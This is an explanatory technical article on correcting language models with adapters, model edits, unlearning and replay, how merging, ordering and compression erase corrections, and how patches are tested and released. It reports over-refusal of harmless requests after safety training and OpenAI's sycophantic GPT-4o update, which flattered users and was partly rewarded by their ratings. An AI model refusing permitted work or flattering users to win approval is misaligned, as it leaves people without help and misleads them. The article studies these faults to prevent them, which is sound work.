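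The researchers blame the hardest training examples. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the training loss, so further training mostly memorised them. The researchers measured this by training models with and without particular examples and comparing their confidence in the right answers. Training on one of the hardest examples raised confidence in its answer by 0.21 after 256 steps and by 0.45 after 2,048, while training on an easy one added almost nothing. Merging then tended to erase what the adapters had learned last. Of the examples that the separate models got right but the merged model got wrong, more than half were among the hardest 30%.

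This is probably bad for patches. The correct dose of talvoxine doesn't follow from a general pattern, and the model has to override its existing answer to learn it. The dose is therefore more like a hard example than an easy one, so it may be among the first things lost in a merge.

In tests of ranks from 16 to 256, higher-rank adapters were more accurate after merging at every length of training, and they lost less accuracy as training continued. This may be because a low-rank adapter has to pack many details into a few directions, so another adapter that overlaps with one of them disturbs several details at once. Back and colleagues found low ranks more efficient for storage. A low rank therefore suits a patch that will be active alone, but a patch that the developer plans to merge may benefit from a higher one.

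Stopping training early also helped. Horoi and colleagues stopped training each adapter when its performance on a validation set levelled off. Accuracy after merging was then 68.0% with task arithmetic and 67.1% with TIES, compared with 61.1% and 50.7% for adapters trained for 2,048 steps. But a patch whose training stops too early may not correct its fault, so the developer should choose between saved versions by testing the merged model.

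### Is there a theoretical limit?

Two theoretical papers describe diminishing returns from merging, but neither gives a maximum number of patches. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights:

average loss = L∞ + A/(k + b)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and k is the number of specialised models merged, up to nine. L∞ is the level that the loss approaches as k grows, A sets how much merging can reduce the loss, and b is a small correction. If b is zero, merging five models gives 80% of the improvement over a single model that merging an unlimited number would give. This is because merging averages the weight changes, and the random differences between them shrink in proportion to 1/k.

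The two studies measured different things, which is why this formula can imply that adding more models never hurts on average while Back and colleagues found a steady decline. The formula describes the average loss on nine subjects in mathematics, science and programming, where the specialised models probably share many useful skills. Back and colleagues asked about details that only one adapter had learned. If a developer averages nine patches, each acts at a ninth of its strength. The talvoxine patch then adds 0.6 points instead of 5.6, and the assistant gives the right dose only 41% of the time. The average loss could keep falling while individual corrections stopped working.

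Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, derived an upper limit for LoRA adapters. They treat each adapter's weights as random numbers with variance σ² and assume that every pair of adapters has the same correlation ρ. Averaging n adapters gives weights with a variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, this levels off at σ²ρ. If each new adapter has to reduce the variance by at least Δ to be worth adding, n can be at most σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ. This limit is lower when the adapters are more similar. With σ² at 1 and Δ at 0.1, it is ten adapters if they are uncorrelated and five if ρ is 0.5.

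The result depends on the choice of Δ, and the proof assumes that performance levels off when variance does. The result concerns the point at which another adapter stops helping, which is different from the point at which it starts to damage the others. In experiments on Gemma-2-2B with one merging method, accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 11.8% with two adapters to 15.8% with four, and was 15.4% with ten. Accuracy on a common-sense test peaked at 71.1% with six adapters and fell to 69.9% with ten. These declines are small, so in practice accuracy mostly levelled off rather than dropping sharply, at least for general skills.

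*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) points out that earlier theory had not explained why LoRA adapters can be merged effectively. Its analysis assumes that the fine-tuning data are orthogonal to the model's original training data. Patches break that assumption because they contradict something the model has already learned.

### Keeping many patches and choosing among them

If the software activates only the patches a request needs, the collection can be much larger. *LoRA on the Go* tested this with 260 adapters for each of three base models. Its method, LoGo, first runs the input through the model with all the adapters attached. In the last layer, it measures the length of the vector that each adapter would add:

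sᵢ = ‖ΔWᵢh‖

Here h is the vector entering that layer at the last token of the input, and ΔWᵢ is adapter i's weight change. LoGo keeps the 20 adapters with the highest scores and weights each by its score sᵢ divided by the sum of the 20 scores. LoGo needs no training, so a developer can add or remove adapters at any time.

LoGo beat methods that require training by up to 3.6% on some kinds of task, but not all. On eight reasoning tests, unpatched Llama-3.1-8B averaged 27.3%. LoGo raised this to 38.3% or 40.0%, depending on how it scored the adapters, but a simpler method that picks adapters by text similarity and averages them reached 42.5%.

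This doesn't show that 20 corrections can work at the same time. The 20 weights add up to 1, so an average adapter acts at a twentieth of its strength. Even if the talvoxine patch scored ten times as high as each of the other 19, its weight would be 0.34, and the assistant would give the right dose 72% of the time. The adapters also responded most strongly to tasks similar to their own, which is useful when several skills can help with one request. With patches, though, a question about one drug may activate corrections for several others.

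Back and colleagues found that selection errors can cancel the advantage of separate adapters. They trained one adapter for each of 15 research papers and chose among them by comparing the question with the text of the papers. This method scored lower than a single adapter trained on all 15 papers. Merging the three most likely adapters with TIES raised the score to about that of the single adapter. Three other selection methods, which use the adapters' own weights, were no better overall.

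They then split long documents into pieces and trained one adapter for each. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The NarrativeQA score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and QuALITY is multiple choice.

| What the model had to work with | NarrativeQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.1 | 32.0% |
| One adapter for the whole document | 27.1 | 42.4% |
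| The most relevant small adapter | 20.0 | 37.8% |
| The three most relevant, merged | 22.4 | 42.4% |
| The full text in the prompt | 33.8 | 70.2% |
| The full text and three merged adapters | 38.8 | 69.2% |

A single adapter trained on everything did at least as well as several adapters trained on separate parts, which supports training one patch on all the corrections when it can hold them. Putting the text in the prompt did better than either. For facts already in a document, such as a drug's leaflet, retrieval is likely to be more accurate than any arrangement of adapters.

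Selecting the right patches also gets harder as the collection grows. Suppose each of 1,000 patches has a detector that wrongly activates it on 0.1% of unrelated requests. Each request then activates, on average, one unrelated patch. Corrections tied to a distinctive name are easier to handle because the software can look for "talvoxine" and its common misspellings, whereas a patch against rude replies has no such keyword.

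### Serving thousands of adapters

Some systems offer thousands of adapters for one base model but usually apply only one per request. The adapters share one copy of the model but are never active in the same computation, so they can't interfere with one another.

The main limits are memory and speed. A thousand patches of 17 MB take up 17 GB, compared with 14 GB for a seven-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight. Compress then Serve, a 2025 method mentioned by He and colleagues, reduces the storage by describing many adapters in terms of shared directions. When Back and colleagues timed 30 questions about one document, a system that held all its small adapters in GPU memory finished sooner than one that reprocessed the full text for every question. Loading adapters from disk for each question was considerably slower.

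A company can therefore serve a thousand hospitals that need one patch each. Fixing a thousand faults in one hospital's assistant is much harder, because the software has to select the right patches for each request, and some requests will need more than one.

### Writing thousands of edits in sequence

Model editing allows the most patches per model. Early methods could insert thousands of facts at once but broke down when edits were made one after another. MEMIT calculates each change by assuming that the matrix is the best fit to all the information already stored in the model, which stops being true after the first edit. It also protects a sample of ordinary text, but not the facts from earlier edits. Small errors therefore build up, and even if they pointed in random directions, 10,000 edits would cause about 100 times as much drift as one.

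Later methods are designed to keep the edits separate. GRACE, from 2022, leaves the model's weights alone and stores each correction with the internal vector of the question that needs it. When a new question produces a vector close enough to a stored one, the correction replaces the layer's output. The correction misses rephrased questions if the permitted distance is too small and affects unrelated questions if it is too large. WISE, from 2024, writes the edits into a copy of one of the model's matrices and uses the copy only for inputs that seem to concern an edited fact. Both methods, like collections of adapters, depend on good selection.

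AlphaEdit changes the original weights but restricts the direction of each change. It multiplies the change Δ by a matrix P that turns the vectors of existing knowledge into zero, or very nearly. For such a vector k,

(W + ΔP)k = Wk

so the layer's output for existing knowledge stays the same. This works as long as ordinary text leaves some directions almost unused.

AlphaEdit's developers found little loss of general ability after 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) largely confirmed this and continued to 10,000 edits. Over that longer run, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell gradually from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, a decline that would make it useless to a hospital.

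*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation. A weight matrix amplifies some directions much more than others, and the model's general abilities depend heavily on the directions it amplifies most. The researchers made 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to a Llama 3 model, in 100 rounds of 100, and tracked how far these directions turned. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, even the best-preserved direction ended below 0.3. The model's scores on general language tests collapsed over the same edits.

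Newer methods can make more edits before the model breaks down. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that three of them, StableEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, largely preserved general abilities over long sequences of edits in which other methods failed. Their updates stay limited in size and interfere only weakly with one another. *HiEdit* (2026) tests a method that learns which layers to change for each fact, making up to 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. In the paper's sample outputs, both early and recent edits still worked after 20,000 edits, whereas the methods it was compared with often lost early edits or produced garbled text. When asked which river the King Harry Ferry crosses, a model edited with AlphaEdit began with "Carrick Roads" and then kept repeating "Carr". The samples don't measure how often each method fails.

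The tests are also easier than a real series of corrections. They mostly use short questions with one short answer, about largely unrelated facts. A hospital's corrections would cluster around the same drugs, and some would replace earlier corrections. Many edits in these tests arrive in batches of 100, while complaints tend to arrive one at a time. Cohen and colleagues also found that a successful edit can change a fact but leave the model's answers about its consequences unchanged. A fault such as giving in to insistent users has no single subject and answer for an editor to rewrite, so a model that can take 20,000 edits to facts may not have room for 20,000 patches to behaviour.

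A developer can run a more realistic test by applying past corrections from its own records in the order they arrived, including revisions. After every hundred corrections, it would repeat the questions for all those still in force, along with a sample of ordinary requests. The limit for that model and method is the number of corrections at which the results fall below the hospital's standard.

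## Does the order of patches and other changes matter?

When a developer trains patches one after another, their order can determine whether they work. In one test on Llama-3-8B, the same two rounds of training left the model refusing 15% of harmless prompts in one order and 75% in the other. Compression, which companies use to make a model cheaper to run, can also erase corrections, and the damage depends on whether the model is compressed before or after it is corrected.

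### Why a sequence differs from a sum

Adding finished adapters together gives the same model in any order. Order does matter when patches are trained in sequence, because each new patch starts from a model that earlier patches have changed. Training adjusts the weights until the model gets the new examples right, even if that reverses part of an earlier correction. The same applies to edits made one after another.

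Suppose the hospital wants its assistant to be more cautious about medical questions. Patch A trains it to refuse questions about doubling a dose of talvoxine and refer the patient to a pharmacist. Staff then complain about needless refusals, so patch B trains it to answer harmless questions, such as whether patients can take talvoxine with food.

We can give each question a refusal score, which the function σ from the DPO formula turns into a probability of refusal. Both scores start at 0, so the assistant refuses each question half the time. Patch A is trained until the risky question scores 3 (95% refusals), and patch B is trained until the harmless one scores −3 (5% refusals). Because the questions concern the same drug, we assume that 80% of any change to one score carries over to the other.

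| Patches | Risky question refused | Harmless question refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A alone | 95% | 92% |
| A and B trained separately, then added | 65% | 35% |
| A, then B | 21% | 5% |
| B, then A | 95% | 79% |
| One patch trained on both questions | 95% | 5% |

When B is applied second, the harmless question already scores 2.4 because of A. B has to lower that score by 5.4 instead of 3, which also lowers the risky question's score by 4.3. The assistant then refuses the risky question less often than it did before either patch. Training on both questions at once meets both targets, but it needs a weight change about three times as large as A's, which raises the risk of side effects.

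Refusals overlap like this in real models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful stay closely linked during safety training, so a model that learns to refuse the harmful ones also refuses more of the harmless ones. Early in training, a small Qwen model also refused about 10% of normal prompts.

### A real pair of opposed corrections

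Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this example in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They trained models to decline questions they could not answer, and also gave them safety training designed to avoid needless refusals. Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety shifted the models' internal vectors in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where the directions matched best.

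The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The harmless prompts sound dangerous, and the trivia questions come from TriviaQA.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Trivia right | Trivia wrong | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 26.4% | 63.1% | 19.8% | 62.9% |
| Admitting ignorance only | 59.6% | 51.6% | 8.7% | 65.5% |
| Safety only | 12.4% | 48.5% | 19.2% | 57.4% |
| Admitting ignorance, then safety | 15.2% | 57.5% | 12.0% | 61.8% |
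| Safety, then admitting ignorance | 74.8% | 42.2% | 8.3% | 46.6% |
| Both at once | 16.0% | 37.9% | 14.2% | 55.4% |

As in the worked example, the training that came last had the stronger effect on refusals. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the model refused more harmless prompts after both rounds (74.8%) than after only learning to admit ignorance (59.6%). The same order also led to more refusals than the reverse order for Qwen2.5-7B (66% compared with 18%) and Gemma-2-9B (84% compared with 32%).

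The over-cautious Llama refused more harmful requests from one test set, 95% compared with 69%, but its MMLU score fell by 16 points, so few developers would choose it. Son and colleagues used full fine-tuning, and adapters might behave differently.

### Editing, unlearning and compression in both orders

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) is the broadest study of order. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues tested 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, mainly on Llama-3 8B, and applied each pair of methods in both orders. The edits, made in ten separate batches of 50, changed answers to factual questions.

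The paper uses two measures. Order-free error is 1 minus the score in the better order, so it shows how well two changes can work together at best. Order sensitivity is the difference between the scores in the two orders. For example, editing with MEMIT and then compressing with Wanda gave an edit success score of 0.70, while the reverse order gave 0.95. The order-free error is 0.05, and the order sensitivity is 0.24 when calculated from the unrounded scores. The paper's printed formula for order-free error uses the worse order, but its description and tables use the better one.

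Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The study compared three methods:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and makes the unwanted text less probable.
- Gradient difference does the same, but adds a term that preserves the model's predictions on ordinary text.
- RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, disturbs the internal vectors for text on the unwanted subject and tries to leave other vectors alone.

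The next table shows results for each method combined with LoRA edits. The unpatched model answered 58% of the hazardous questions correctly and scored 62% on MMLU. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Order | Edit success | Hazardous questions right | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits, then gradient ascent | 0% | 28% | 29% |
| Gradient ascent, then edits | 100% | 34% | 36% |
| Edits, then gradient difference | 44% | 30% | 45% |
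| Gradient difference, then edits | 100% | 54% | 59% |
| Edits, then RMU | 100% | 30% | 52% |
| RMU, then edits | 100% | 29% | 56% |

Gradient ascent completely erased the LoRA edits when applied after them, but it also left the model barely better than guessing on MMLU. The edits disappeared because the method had wrecked the model, so this extreme case is weak evidence of how two well-made patches would interact. RMU hardly affected the edits in either order. It also worked well with MEMIT when both changed the same layers, so their compatibility did not depend on changing separate layers.

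The result for gradient difference is more worrying. On its own, this method reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to 26%, but LoRA edits on unrelated facts then raised it to 54%, almost the original level. This is a clear exception to Kolbeinsson and colleagues' conclusion that, gradient ascent aside, editing does not disrupt unlearning. The result fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that many unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. A patch for a drug dose could bring back knowledge that an earlier patch had suppressed, and questions about the drug would not reveal this.

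### What compression does to a patch

The two main forms of compression are quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero. In the table, AWQ and GPTQ reduce each weight from 16 bits to about four, while SparseGPT and Wanda remove the stated share of the weights. The last column gives the range of MMLU scores across both editors and both orders.

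| Compression | LoRA edits first | LoRA edits second | MEMIT edits first | MEMIT edits second | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 89% | – | 61% |
| AWQ | 91% | 100% | 93% | 92% | 58–59% |
| GPTQ | 58% | 21% | 84% | 81% | 57–59% |
| SparseGPT, 25% | 86% | 85% | 87% | 91% | 59–60% |
| Wanda, 25% | 87% | 95% | 70% | 95% | 59–60% |
| Wanda, 45% | 37% | 74% | 75% | 72% | 49–51% |

MMLU scores barely reflect this. With four-bit compression, the success rate of the LoRA edits ranged from 21% to 100%, while MMLU scores stayed between 57% and 59%. This is expected because 50 edited facts have little effect on the score of a broad exam. A hospital that checked only the general score after compressing its assistant could easily miss that the talvoxine fault had returned.

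LoRA did poorly overall. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues counted which editor combined best with compression on each measure, MEMIT was best 14 times, ordinary fine-tuning nine times and LoRA four times. This is partly because the LoRA edits were weaker even without compression, when they worked on only 71% of rephrased questions, compared with 85% for MEMIT.

The training recipe may also have contributed to this result. The adapters here changed only two of the attention matrices in each layer, and Thinking Machines Lab later got much better results by applying adapters to the feed-forward layers. The adapters here also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 5.5 to 19.3, a sign of large side effects. A better-trained adapter might survive compression better.

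The best order depends on the type of change. Most of the edits worked better when made after compression, but unlearning usually worked better before it. With RMU for unlearning and GPTQ for compression, for example, the model answered 27% of the hazardous questions correctly if unlearning came first and 45% if it came second.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend compressing a model first, then unlearning, then editing, when all three changes are needed. Their results only weakly support this order. On the chat version of Llama-3 8B, it ranked fourth of six for edit success, at 87%, while the best order reached 99% and the worst 75%.

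These experiments date from 2024 and used models with at most nine billion weights. Some order effects depended on the model. The gap of 0.24 between applying MEMIT before Wanda and applying it after shrank to 0.01 or less on models from Mistral and Yi, so a developer should test both orders on its own model instead of copying the best order from another.

### Longer sequences of safety training and unlearning

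In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained LoRA adapters for programming, summarising German text and answering science questions, merging each one into the weights before training the next. They tried all six orders. None of the training data was harmful, but every order led to the same losses of safety described earlier for customer fine-tuning.

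Llama-3-8B answered 5.8% of harmful requests before it received any adapters and between 19.6% and 52.1% after it had received them all, depending on the order. Adding the science adapter first raised the rate only to 10.4%, but when that adapter came last, the final rate averaged 47.7%. A developer who tested it on the original model would have badly underestimated the risk of adding it later.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, also found that the losses accumulate, but that order made little difference. They adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, law and programming in turn, and combined its refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias into one safety score. The score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the first domain, 61.5 after the second and 43.6 after the third. Across all six possible orders, the final score was between 40.5 and 44.9. The two studies used different models, tasks and scores,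 so it's unclear why they disagree about order.

When the safety training happens may matter more. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) compared training a model for safety and then for a skill with doing the reverse. According to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, safety declined more when the skill came second. This suggests repeating, or at least retesting, safety patches after other changes.

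Unlearning requests also arrive one at a time, and a test after one change can be misleading. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that a single removal did little harm, but 25 in a row caused a rapid decline. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), one version of a method kept about as much wanted knowledge as its rival after the first two requests, but its score fell from 0.415 to 0.103 on the third. A stronger version lost only 3% of wanted knowledge over four requests, but became worse at forgetting.

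A later request can even reverse an earlier one. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) found that models using one common method tended to relearn what had previously been removed. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (2025) avoids rewriting the same weights by training a separate module for each request, with a gate that controls when the module is active. However, it weakens the modules as their number grows, which could be a problem for corrections that need their full strength.

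### Replaying examples from earlier patches

The simplest protection is replay, which mixes examples from earlier patches into the training data for each new one. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. The safety examples included 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless requests that looked harmful.

They used these examples in two ways. One trained the model to give the good answers supplied with the examples, and the other trained it to keep the scores that the original model gave to each possible token. The full loss is

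L = task loss + β · (loss on the supplied answers) + α · (squared difference from the original scores)

Setting α or β to zero switches off one of the two terms. The figures below are averages over three orders of the tasks.

| Replay method | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3-8B: harmless requests refused |
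|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replaying supplied answers went far beyond preserving Mistral's behaviour and acted as a strong new safety patch, with the usual increase in needless refusals. Matching the original scores kept both models close to their original behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the harmless ones.

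The mix of examples also matters. In two of the orders on Mistral, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples reduced needless refusals by 11 to 15 percentage points and raised harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

Replay added only about 10% to the number of training steps, and scores on the three tasks hardly changed. But the developer has to keep the old examples, which may be difficult if they contain patients' messages.

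A developer can use the supplied answers for faults it has already corrected and match existing scores for everything else, which is another form of drift penalty. Those scores should come from a model that includes all the earlier patches. If they come from the original base model, and the comparison prompts include questions about talvoxine, the penalty will pull the answer back towards 400 mg.

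Replay may protect less in other settings. When safety examples made up 10% of Guo and colleagues' training data, the final safety score rose from 43.6 to 64.8, still far below the original 91.4.

### Restricting changes to unused directions

Training can also avoid the directions that existing behaviour depends on, much as AlphaEdit does for edits. Guo and colleagues run 500 safety examples through the model and measure which changes to the adapter would most affect its answers. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the effect. During training on a new task, they remove those directions from each proposed change g:

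g′ = g − V(Vᵀg)

The columns of V are the protected directions. If g is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), g′ is (0, 4).

In the example of patches A and B, this would keep the risky question's refusal score at 3 while still letting patch B lower the harmless question's score to −3, though patch B would need a weight change about two-thirds larger. Real patches affect many questions and layers at once, so the protection is never this complete.

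The full method also penalises drift on safety examples, relaxes the restriction in layers that matter less for safety, and replays examples if a safety check gets noticeably worse. It ended with a safety score of 85.2, compared with 43.6 for ordinary LoRA training. Across the six orders, its final safety score varied only from 83.9 to 85.2.

O-LoRA, an earlier method that only keeps each adapter at right angles to the previous ones, reached just 48.7. This is unsurprising, because the safety behaviour was in the original model, not in any earlier adapter.

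The important directions also change during training. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that the parts of a model responsible for refusals change gradually during safety training. When Guo and colleagues kept their protected directions fixed instead of updating them after each task, the final score fell by 5.1 points.

The method slowed each training step by 17.8%, and finding the directions took about 12 minutes per task. Performance on the new tasks was 1.3 points lower than with ordinary training. Safety still fell by about two points per task and reached 81.6 after five tasks. A long series of patches could eventually use up the free directions, although this didn't happen in the five tasks tested. None of the study's main benchmarks measures needless refusals.

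That omission matters because a related method, SafeLoRA, increased refusals of harmless requests. SafeLoRA adjusts an adapter after training to fit the directions in which safety training had moved the model's weights. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that it reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting did not improve Mistral's safety.

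### Retraining one patch on every recorded fault

Training one new patch on all the recorded examples, as already described for conflicting patches, also stops their original order from affecting the result and removes any accumulated errors. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes unlearning in one batch as easier than in several rounds for the same reason. *ICCU* (2026) assumes that developers will collect unlearning requests and process them periodically, because updating a model for every request is impractical.

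Only one of these studies directly tested joint training, and its results were mixed. When Son and colleagues trained Llama on both kinds of refusal at once, it refused 16.0% of harmless prompts, close to the rate for the better order. But it answered only 37.9% of trivia questions correctly, fewer than in either order, and its MMLU score was 6.5 points below that of the better order. Qwen and Gemma showed the same pattern. Joint training therefore avoided the disastrous results of the worse order but did not match the better one. Son and colleagues only shuffled the two datasets together, so a drift penalty or a better balance of examples might have helped.

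The amount of training and testing depends on how often the developer retrains on all the patches so far. Suppose the hospital's assistant collects 40 patches with 1,000 examples each. Training them one after another uses 40,000 examples, or 44,000 with 10% replay. Retraining on all the patches so far after every tenth patch adds 100,000, and doing so after every patch would use 820,000 in all. The developer also has to repeat every patch's tests after each retraining.

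Joint training also requires someone to keep the examples up to date. If the regulator has lowered the maximum dose of talvoxine from 40 mg to 30 mg, a sequence of patches will probably leave the model with the right answer because the 30 mg patch came last. Joint training uses all the examples together, so the developer has to remove the 40 mg examples first or the new patch will learn both doses.

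## How is a patch tested, released and moved to a new base model?

A patch can pass its own tests and still cause a fault when a developer releases it alongside other changes, so the final tests have to cover the exact combination that users will get. When a new base model arrives, the developer usually has to train the patch again. Copying the old adapter to the new model has worked in some experiments, but in others it halved accuracy.

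### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them in one model. The update it describes included changes to training, rather than adapters, that were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes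 favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, but it did not publish an experiment that isolates the cause.

The combined model generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which one of the changes had trained the model to win.

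By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

OpenAI then changed its review process. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. The company added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had already promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

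### A test plan for one patch

The table shows a test plan for the talvoxine patch.

| What to test | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | Each question from the complaints, asked 300 times | The correction works only some of the time |
| Rewordings | Misspelled names, numbers of tablets, "Is 300 mg too much?" | The patch has memorised sentences |
| Other languages | The same questions in every language patients use | The correction works only in English |
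| Long conversations | The dose question after fifty messages, or after a nurse insists on 400 mg | The old answer returns under pressure |
| Held-out test of the wider fault | Doses of drugs that are not in the training examples | The patch has removed one symptom of a wider fault |
| Regressions | Other drugs, ordinary requests, questions the assistant should decline | The patch has damaged other behaviour |
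| Other patches | All of the above with every active patch loaded | The patches interfere with each other |

The number of repetitions depends on how rare a failure has to be. A model that gives the wrong dose 1% of the time has a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 correct answers in a row are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The same strength of evidence for a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

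*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important test cases, including past failures, and running them automatically after any change to the model, the prompt templates, the system's search ranking, or a large part of its documents. The aim is to find new errors or weaker refusals, not to get identical text every time.

*RADE* (2026) adds a set of fresh questions that differ from the usual ones. This also guards against a developer gradually training its patches to pass the fixed set. It proposes a simple measure of change between versions:

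D = the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes

The types are outcomes such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D would rise if a patch made the assistant refuse more questions about medicines, but not if the patch changed a dose in an answer from 40 mg to 400 mg. The developer therefore also has to check whether the answers are correct.

### Regressions that average scores hide

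An average score can stay the same while many individual answers change. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained adapters for the same tasks on older and newer models. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%. But the answers to 10.3% of all questions went from right to wrong, while slightly more went from wrong to right.

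They cut these regressions by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5% by training the new adapter further. Wherever it predicted the wrong word, they trained it towards the old model's prediction, and elsewhere towards the new model's. The extra training helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models. Qwen3-8B scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, but missed 29.3% of the questions the older model had answered correctly. On school mathematics, the figure was only 2.6%. The older model answered the MMLU-Pro questions without reasoning first and got about 41% right, so some of the correct answers that Qwen3-8B failed to match were probably lucky guesses.

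Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that would predict which correct answers an update will turn wrong. The new model's confidence worked fairly well on MMLU-Pro when they already knew which answers had been right before the update. When they didn't know, it scored 0.59 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Other signals did better on programming, but none was best on every test. The developer therefore has to run the old questions again.

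Some regressions affect instruction following or output format rather than knowledge. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and another added extra data around its output. Either could break software that reads the model's replies. One database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day. The paper suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change, but random variation in the model's output could also explain the failure.

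To separate a patch's effects from random variation, the developer can run the unpatched model twice and count how many answers change. Suppose a patch corrects 50 answers in a set of 1,000 and spoils 40. The net gain is 10, with a standard error of about √(50 + 40), or 9.5, so the gain may be due to chance. Someone should still read the 40 spoiled answers, because one new error in a drug dose matters more than several badly formatted replies.

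### Testing patches together

Twenty patches form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible subsets. If a full round of tests takes ten minutes, testing every pair takes about 32 hours and testing every subset takes about 20 years.

Most of those subsets will never occur in use. If all 20 patches are always active, the developer can test the full set, then the full set with each patch removed in turn. That takes 21 rounds, or three and a half hours, and lets the developer later withdraw any one patch without creating an untested combination. If software activates at most two patches per request, there are 211 possible combinations, including single patches and none. Allowing three adds another 1,140. Testing pairs alone may not be enough, since the GPT-4o fault may have needed more than two changes.

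When the full set fails, the developer can switch off half the patches and test again, then keep halving the group that contains the fault. This finds one faulty patch among 20 in about five rounds. If the fault disappears whichever half is off, it probably comes from patches in different halves acting together, and the developer has to test combinations of patches from both halves.

### Staged release and rollback

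A developer can simulate a release before any user sees the new model. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. It searches these replies for new faults and estimates how often each known fault will occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how researchers then check the estimates by repeating the measurements on real traffic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tested the method on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations, and it worked. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at any usage data. However, the method could miss faults that build up over many of the new model's replies, because the new model writes only the next reply in a conversation that an older model conducted.

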